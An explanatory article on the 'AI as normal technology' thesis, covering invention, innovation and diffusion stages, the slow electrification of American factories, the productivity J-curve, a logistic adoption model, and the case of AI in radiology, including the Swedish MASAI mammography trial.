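# Invention, innovation and diffusion as separate stages of AI progress

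## The three stages and where the scheme comes from

In technological change, invention is the discovery of a new method, innovation is turning that method into something people can use, and diffusion is the spread of the result through a society. Economists and sociologists have used these terms for most of a century without fully agreeing on what each one covers. In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied them to artificial intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concluded that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, even if AI methods improve very fast.

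The word "normal" is slightly misleading here, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to have profound effects too. Electricity and the internet are general-purpose technologies, meaning that many sectors use them and they keep prompting further inventions there. An electric motor can drive a loom or a lift, but somebody has to design the loom and the lift around it. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the view that AI is something like a separate species, on its way to superintelligence, and that the history of earlier technologies is no guide to it.

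Kapoor and Narayanan's definitions also appear in their newsletter of the same name. *Invention* is the development of new methods that make AI better at various tasks. Their example is the large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text and can then write, translate or code. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is a decision by one person, team or firm to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to firms, social norms and laws.

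In software, for example, invention is a laboratory training a language model that can write code. Innovation is a company building a code editor around the model, so that a programmer can ask for changes inside open files. A programmer or an engineering team then decides to use the editor, which is called adoption. Diffusion is the wider spread as others follow and people who never learned to program start making small apps of their own. It also includes a slower change in how the software business works.

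Narayanan described that slower change to the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in 2025. Today a company writes a large business program once, and thousands of clients adapt their workflows to it. If a prompt could produce such a program, selling everyone the same one would make little sense, and developers would instead work with each client to generate software for a single team or even a single person. Narayanan expects this change to take decades and thinks its pace depends little on how fast models improve.

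### Four stages, four kinds of evidence

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor refine the scheme by splitting development into models and products, and diffusion into two parts. Individuals first have to learn what a tool is good for and where it goes wrong. Diffusion also requires structural, organisational and legal changes, which often need many parties to act together. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan calls these two parts "early adoption" and "adaptation", and assigns a kind of evidence to each of the four stages. The speed limits below combine the slides with the essay's argument.

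| Stage | Software example | Evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (methods) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas; computing costs |
| Innovation (products) | AI code editor | Uplift studies | Capability-reliability gap; the need to learn from use |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Software made for one team or person | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

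The evidence column matters because people often mistake one kind of evidence for another. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with scored answers, can show that a new method beats an old one. But a coding benchmark has to leave out much of what software engineers do, because its designers want public data and automatic marking. An uplift study compares people's work with and without an AI tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think the only sure way to learn whether an application is useful is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions.

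Surveys can also mislead if they count users but not hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it infrequently, and total use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Economic indicators such as productivity are the last entry in the column and the only one that bears directly on whether AI has transformed an economy.

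Herding is the speed limit that applies to researchers themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the decades when the field sidelined neural networks, the technique behind all of today's leading models. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

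The *capability-reliability gap* is the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does right every time. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a major barrier to useful agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95 times in 100, with errors independent of one another, will finish a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 36 times in 100. One good run is enough for a demonstration, but customers want every run to succeed. Narayanan told O'Reilly that people who have learned how to do something in a piece of software expect it to work the same way next time, and some AI product launches have gone badly because it did not.

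Safety concerns slow both the building of products and their spread. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its accuracy in testing came from cases doctors had already recognised. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain an earlier finding. They had compiled about 50 applications that predict individuals' behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessments of criminal risk, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression. They attribute the lag largely to safety, because testers cannot easily foresee how a complicated model will fail. That is probably part of the reason, but simple models may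 also survive in these fields because complicated ones predict little better there, in which case the lag would be less of a delay than it looks.

### What the thesis claims

The thesis is that AI's effects come slowly because the later stages are slow. It includes no forecast that AI methods will stall. The September 2025 guide says that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and the original essay says that the argument holds even if methods could speed up without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss limits on methods, including herding, but the thesis does not depend on them.

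Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these new sympathisers might have misunderstood them. A weak model does not support their view. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough does not count against it, but evidence that better models speed up the later stages would.

The guide also describes the thesis as so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. The thesis seems to combine two claims. The first is that there is a long causal chain between a new capability and a social effect. The second is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it.

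[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read "Two claims are in play here."]

The scheme makes a causal claim and a claim about rates. The first is that a capability affects the economy only through products and use, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that the later stages take decades and that greater capability does not shorten them much. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, and most of the serious disagreement is about the second.

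*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two views of how quickly AI will diffuse. On the slow view, regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure delay adoption however capable the system is. Proponents of rapid diffusion reply that a sufficiently capable system, unlike earlier technologies such as the loom or the lift, might adapt itself to each organisation, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job. Existing data do not settle the question. People have taken up AI unusually fast, but its aggregate economic effects have been hard to find. This pattern is consistent with slow integration and also with the start of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity lags while firms reorganise and then rises.

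Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start building better AI systems in a self-sustaining way. In May 2026 they wrote that slow diffusion supports their view of jobs and growth, but that the argument does not extend to attackers, who can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

### Schumpeter, Rogers and Ding

Writers often call the three-part sequence Schumpeterian, which is partly right. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter separated invention from innovation in *Business Cycles* (1939). In Schumpeter's account, an invention had no economic effect until an entrepreneur put it into practice, and entrepreneurs could innovate without any new invention. Later writers added diffusion and made the three into a sequence.

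Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (models) from innovation (products) much as Schumpeter did, but they draw the line between innovation and diffusion differently. Schumpeter counted new markets and new ways of organising a business as innovation, so by his definition a firm that rebuilt its work around AI would be innovating, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would call this diffusion.

A footnote in the guide says that the framework was adapted from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which Everett Rogers, a professor of rural sociology, popularised in a 1962 book. Rogers used "innovation" in yet another sense. In the definition that Saylor Academy quotes, an innovation is an idea, practice or object that its adopters perceive as new, so the word refers to what spreads rather than to a stage of development.

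Rogers also divided adoption into five steps, which *Social Science Theories in Software Engineering Research* (2022) lists: a person learns of the innovation, forms an opinion, decides, puts it to use, and keeps or abandons it. Adoption in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense is the decision, the third step. According to *The Deployment Wall* (2026), which applies Rogers to AI in companies, most failures come in the last two steps. A count of licences sold therefore includes firms that have decided to adopt AI but may still fail to put it to use or keep it.

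Di Benedetto's *Diffusion of Innovation* defines diffusion as the aggregate of individual adoptions across a market. Narayanan and Kapoor also include laws, norms and the structure of firms, and much of their case that diffusion will take decades depends on that addition. This reflects the influence of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from using a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first. Narayanan and Kapoor applied this idea to China in May 2025. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in models, but saw a more serious lag in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

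Critics of Rogers object that diffusion need not pass through distinct stages without feedback. Critics of the linear model of innovation similarly deny that research leads to use in only one direction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is feedback between products and their use. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary whose draft they reviewed, goes further and argues that every earlier step, including invention, depends on lessons from later ones. If that were true, slow diffusion would also slow progress in methods, but the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not depend on this stronger claim.

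### Telling the stages apart

Foundation models make invention and innovation harder to separate. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it for each. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new. Machine learning spared programmers from writing the logic of each task, provided they could collect examples. Language models then made a translation application almost trivial to build. Far enough up the ladder, users might simply ask a model for what they want, with no product stage in between.

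Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that consequential work will go this way. Their counterexample is the recommender system on a social media site, which runs on increasingly general models but still needs roughly a million lines of other code.

Two questions apply to any particular use of AI. The first is whether an observer can tell the stages apart, by dating the method and the product separately and measuring use. The second is which stage limits the speed of progress. If a capability goes unused for years after models have it, the delay lies in products or diffusion. If the product and willing users already exist, and the effects arrive only with a better model, invention was the constraint. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires the delay to lie in products or diffusion across most of the economy, and to remain there as models improve.

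## Electric motors in factories: the historical model of slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for a delay of decades is the electric motor. American factories began using motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer", a short 1990 article. Economists were then struggling to explain why businesses had bought so many computers but gained so little productivity. David argued that electricity had been in much the same position around 1900, two decades after the first power stations.

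*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) is the source of much of the detail about the factories. It is a history based on what engineers and manufacturers wrote at the time.

### Dating the stages

Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that a moving magnet could produce a current, and practical generators, or dynamos, were on sale by the 1870s. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881. A factory probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, but motors then usually had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced the first reliable larger motors in 1885, and about 250 of them were running in American cities by the end of 1886. Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current induction motor in 1888, and Westinghouse was selling it four years later.

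Invention and the first products therefore came within a few years of each other, but widespread use took much longer. The table combines figures from Devine and from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

| Year | Electric share of the power driving factory machinery | Typical use of motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | One motor turns the old shafts |
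| 1899 | Just under 5% | Some new plants give each group of machines a motor |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | One motor per group of machines |
| 1919 | 53% | Groups still common; single-machine motors spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | One motor per machine |

The usual measure of the result is total factor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, estimate that it grew in American manufacturing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already boomed in the previous decade.

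### From one motor to many

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when only a few machines were working. Turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

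The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the looms stayed where they were. The owners saw this as an improvement that changed only the power source of a system they knew how to run, though it looks timid in hindsight.

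During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. One shop could now work overtime while the others stood still, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Manufacturers typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal this way. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

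The last step, putting a motor on every machine, was hard to justify by the power bill. A motor that drove a group of machines only had to handle their average load, because they rarely all worked hard at once, but a motor on a single machine had to handle that machine's peak load. Individual motors therefore needed five to seven times as much total capacity, and equipping a plant with them usually cost somewhat more.

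The benefits were in production. Without shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the plant. Cranes could travel where the belts had been, and lamps and skylights could light the floor properly. Manufacturers could also add a department without rehanging the shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers and found that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Such reports probably came mostly from factories where motors had worked well, but they show that some manufacturers understood the main advantage of motors two decades before the productivity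 surge.

### Why it took another twenty years

Old factories were part of the reason electrification took so long. David and Wright argue that it did not pay to scrap a serviceable plant designed around shafts, so many owners waited until the investment boom of the 1920s to build new ones. The new plants were often single-storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to support heavy shafting. This part of the delay belongs to the stage Narayanan calls adaptation.

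But some of the delay came from the time it took to develop suitable products. In 1901, toolmakers did not generally design machines to connect directly to a motor. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their range, but as late as 1928 a textbook described the built-in motor only as a trend.

Cheap power also arrived slowly, and it required further invention as well as construction. Alternating current made it economical to transmit electricity over long distances, and the steam turbine made large power stations much cheaper to run. David dates the main technical components of a universal supply system to about 1902 or 1903. The real price of electricity fell only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In 1909 manufacturers still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but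 by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57% of it.

The productivity surge came about four decades after Edison's power stations, but closer to two decades after the supply system was complete. People usually quote the longer figure, which overstates how long diffusion alone took because it includes years when the technology itself was unfinished.

Rising wages also contributed to the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. By the early 1920s, the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50 to 70% higher relative to the general price level than a decade before. Employers had a strong reason to economise on labour just as cheap power and new factory designs became available. David and Wright treat the two developments as largely independent and attribute the size of the surge to their happening at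 the same time.

*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) examines individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The delays in adoption point to gaps in the electricity transmission and financial markets that factories needed to electrify. A manufacturer that could get power and credit could apparently benefit without waiting for the whole economy to reorganise.

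Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers were about as electrified as America's. David and Wright think that later adopters could avoid the pioneers' mistakes. If so, much of the American delay was time spent working out how to use motors, which later adopters did not have to repeat. AI may also spread faster once a few firms have found ways of organising work around it that others can copy. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, but this was still far below the American rate of the 1920s.

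### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory takes time and money, but national accounts mostly don't count the result as an asset. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) shows how this omission distorts productivity statistics.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity has fallen by 10%, although the ten workers are building something valuable. When the redesign is finished, all 100 go back to production and make 115 units. Statisticians record a large jump in productivity, although some of the extra output is a return on the earlier investment. The error in measured productivity dips and then rises over time, roughly like the letter J.

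Across a whole economy, official statistics understate productivity growth when this hidden investment grows faster than the stock of hidden assets it has built up, as it usually does early in the life of a general-purpose technology. Later the stock grows faster than the investment, and the statistics overstate productivity growth. The error disappears once both grow at the same steady rate, even if firms keep investing. This is why Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find almost no distortion from research and development, a mature kind of investment, and a large one from software. In the version of the paper published in 2021, they estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, after adjusting for hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software.

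Brynjolfsson and colleagues were more cautious about AI. For AI to explain the whole slowdown in American growth after 2010, firms would have had to make about $107 billion of unrecorded investment in 2017, roughly three to four times their visible spending on AI. The researchers did not find that ratio implausible, but visible spending had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so they concluded that AI could not account for most of the slowdown.

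David described a real delay in productivity gains, since a mill that ran its old shafts from a new motor gained little. The J-curve instead describes a measurement error, in which true productivity may be growing well while the official figure is flat.

The J-curve can also be used to explain away failures, because money spent on a reorganisation that fails lowers measured productivity just as much as money spent on one that works. David warned that some of the effort in any such transition goes into approaches that fail. Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to distinguish successful investment from waste by using stock-market values to estimate what the hidden assets are worth. That helps only if investors are right about the technology, which is part of what is in dispute.

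### A model with numbers

Economists often describe adoption with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace this approach to Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. In its simplest form the curve is:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which that share reaches one half, and k sets the speed of adoption. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years. With k = 0.14 and t0 = 1919, the curve fits the factory figures fairly well. It gives 6%, 20%, 50% and 80% for 1899, 1909, 1919 and 1929, when the actual shares were about 5%, 25%, 53% and 78%.

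Suppose AI capability doubles every year, so that after ten years it is 1,024 times its starting level. Suppose also that a firm that has fully adapted to AI can raise its output by at most 20%, and that its gain approaches this ceiling as capability grows. If C is capability relative to the start, the firm's gain is 20% × (1 − 1/C). Finally, suppose adoption starts at 1% of the economy and spreads as fast as the electric motor did.

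After ten years, 3.9% of the economy has adopted AI. Each adopter gains almost the full 20%, so total output is about 0.8% higher than it would have been without AI. Capability has grown a thousandfold while output has barely increased, which is the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The result depends heavily on k. In the table below adoption always starts at 1%, so a larger k also brings the midpoint forward.

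| k | Years until half have adopted | Adoption after 10 years | Gain in total output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (factory motors) | 33 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 17% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 60% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 5 | Over 99% | 20% |

At about twice the speed of the electric motor, the effect is still modest after a decade, but at three and a half times that speed it is very large. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) uses the same combination of exponential capability and logistic adoption to stress-test the economy, and also treats the speed of diffusion as critical. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adjust to the loss of jobs, which fast adoption may not.

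The conclusion can fail in two other ways, even if k starts at 0.14. One is that the gain per adopter may have no limit. If adopters gain 1% at the start and the gain doubles each year along with capability, then after ten years the 3.9% who have adopted AI add about 40% to total output. Slow diffusion keeps the total effect small only if there is a limit to what each user can get from a better model. Most jobs probably have such a limit, at least until the job itself changes, but it is an assumption of the example and does not follow from the logistic curve.

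The other is that k may rise because better models help organisations adapt to them, as proponents of rapid diffusion expect. If k starts at 0.14 and rises by 0.1 each year, 79% of the economy has adopted AI after ten years and output is about 16% higher. But after two years adoption is about 1.5%, compared with 1.3% with a constant k, so it would be hard to tell from early adoption figures whether k was rising.

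The logistic curve is a simplification because it counts adopters and ignores how much they use the technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies does not follow that curve once intensity of use is included. In factories, for example, a quarter of power was electric by 1909, but most of that electricity still turned shafts.

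### Have adoption lags become shorter?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, including electricity, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these dates from how use of each technology grew. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology reaches a country and then more slowly, so the bend in the country's curve shows roughly when the technology arrived. A 2008 version of the paper put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. Comin and Hobijn also found that the speeding-up went on throughout the two centuries, starting long before digital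 technology.

The 45-year average is easy to misuse in arguments about AI. It measures how long technologies took to reach a country, averaged across rich and poor countries, and excludes the time each country then took to reorganise its economy. By this measure, AI has already arrived almost everywhere, since anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of that fall may be an artifact of the data, since a technology invented after 2000 has not existed long enough to show a lag of 40 years. The direction of the change still agrees with Comin and Hobijn's result.

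Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies while falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues see the first signs of convergence in intensity for technologies since 2000, but on average developing economies still use technologies only about half as intensively as advanced economies do. The historical record therefore gives good reason to expect AI to arrive quickly, but much less reason to expect firms to use it well soon afterwards.

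### How far the comparison holds for AI

A k of 0.14 is probably too low for AI, because AI runs on equipment people already have. A factory in 1900 usually had to generate its own electricity or wait for a utility, whereas most offices today have computers and a network connection. Much of the delay in factories had causes that do not apply to AI. Expensive power held factories back until well into the 1910s. A firm that wants to try a language model faces no comparable obstacle, and it does not have to demolish a building.

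The rest of the delay may still persist, as it did with personal computers, which firms bought quickly but were slow to reorganise around. David describes how, by 1990, many companies were using them as terminals for the old mainframe, which required only a small fraction of their capabilities. Managers had started with whatever was easiest for the organisation, much as mill owners had when they connected a motor to the existing shafts. Co-invention, the work of devising new processes to suit a technology, takes time even after a firm has the machines.

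David also answered the economist Jack Triplett, who argued that the comparison was worthless because the price of computing had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity. David cited estimates that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, while the price of electricity fell by 7.0% a year from 1899 to 1948. Triplett thought the computing figure was too low. David's more important reply was that the pace of diffusion depends on how hard it is to change the rest of the production system, rather than on price, and a cheaper machine does little to make those changes easier.

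The complaint that one or two historical cases prove little is harder to answer, and David largely agreed with it. He found that factory motors from 1899 to 1914 and computers from 1979 to 1997 had spread at almost the same rate, about 26% a year on comparable measures, but warned that the match was more likely than not a coincidence. He thought the history of electricity showed that 1990 was too early to be disappointed with computers, but could not show whether or when a productivity surge would come.

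Expert opinion is a poor substitute for more historical cases. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is longer than American factories took to electrify, but such answers can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded.

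Manufacturers did not need to redesign their factories to benefit from the earlier switch from water power to steam in the nineteenth century. They kept their shafts, belts and layouts. Devine notes that they switched mainly because steam was available in more places and seasons, and because of its direct cost. Some uses of AI may be similar. For example, a translator who drafts with a language model can work faster the same day, in the same job. Electricity is the better guide where the larger gains depend on reorganizing the work of many people.

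## Radiology: fast methods in a regulated profession

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, seemed able to benefit from AI with much less reorganisation than a factory would need. Their images were already digital, and reading a scan resembles the pattern recognition that neural networks do well. These methods improved quickly in the 2010s, and companies turned them into more than a thousand products. But American hospitals want more radiologists than they can hire, and a doctor still signs nearly every report.

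### From image recognition to hospital use

The key advance in methods came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest with a deep neural network. Researchers soon trained similar networks on medical images. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It is free and can classify a scan in under a second.

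At a conference in 2016, Hinton had already advised people to stop training radiologists, saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Those ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) that Hinton said in 2025 he had been speaking only about image analysis. He was partly right on that narrower point, since models now match or beat radiologists at detecting many specific conditions. But a hospital cannot replace a radiologist with a model that detects only one condition, such as pneumonia.

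Products followed the methods within a few years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI device in 1995 and only ten in the first decade, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026) counts 25 radiology devices on the market in 2016. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) gives radiology's share as 76%. That is roughly 1,200 radiology devices, about fifty times the number in 2016.

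The list counts products but doesn't show how much they are used. Most devices are designed to detect one condition in one kind of image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans American radiologists read. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

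The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of them for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* quotes an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations.

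### The Swedish mammography trial

Most of these devices reached the market with little evidence. IntuitionLabs reports that data from a randomised trial was cited for only 1.6% of 691 cleared devices. The best evidence comes from breast screening, especially a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and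 two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images with scores of 8 or more. The radiologists had instructions to read each image before switching on the marks.

The researchers then waited at least two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whose last scan looked clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines results from both papers.

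| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
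| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rise in recalls could have been due to chance. The evidence for a reduction in interval cancers is weaker. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which the data do not establish.

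The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have shown up at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity does not show how many were harmless, because finding harmless cancers would raise it too. However, most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

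Studies in other countries also found higher detection rates with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in *PRAIM*, a study of 463,094 women in Germany, the rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. But the large saving in work under the Swedish procedure came from dropping the second reading in most cases. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the procedure would not save them this work.

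MASAI also shows roughly how long proper testing takes. The first woman joined in April 2021 and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, when the version of Transpara in the trial was years old. A better model could not have shortened the two-year wait for cancers to appear. Adoption seems to have been fairly easy once there was evidence. Kristina Lång, who led the study, says that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, and that in principle they only have to connect the software to their existing systems.

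### Why a good model can fail in a hospital

Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Hospitals use different scanners and record data in different ways. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and ambiguous diagnoses out of their training data, although radiologists see both often. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make on a scan. Among models from 2024 whose developers gave the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Each hospital therefore has to check a model on its own patients, even if it has done well elsewhere.

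Epic's sepsis tool is the standard example of the risk of skipping this step. Epic already supplied the hospitals' record systems, so the tool was easy to install, and hundreds of American hospitals had it before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. The test covered about 38,000 hospital stays and measured how often the tool ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not. Guessing would score 50%. The tool scored 63%, compared with the 76 to 83% Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised an alarm in 18% of all stays.

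Radiology had a similar experience with computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001, and radiologists received $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But when researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the seven clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

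Part of the trouble was that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without them caught 68%. Many apparently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer. Better models do not remove this problem and may make it worse, because people find it hard to stay alert when errors are rare.

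Hospitals can respond by tracking how each radiologist uses the AI. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, suggests talking to anyone who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate. This is the kind of co-invention that factory owners had to do with motors, and much of it still has to be done. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training about AI.

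### Approval, liability and payment

The FDA holds software that assists a radiologist to a much lower standard than software that works alone. Developers of assistive tools generally have to show that their tool performs as well as one already on the market. An autonomous tool must also detect and reject scans that it cannot read reliably. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few autonomous tools the FDA has authorised. Clinics may use it only on adults who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and it must refer patients to a specialist if their photographs are too poor to read. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so hospitals often use software that is behind the best available.

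Regulatory approval does not settle who pays for the software's mistakes. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one software fault could harm many patients at once. Many policies cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR instead compensates clinics for the software's errors if they have followed the FDA's conditions.

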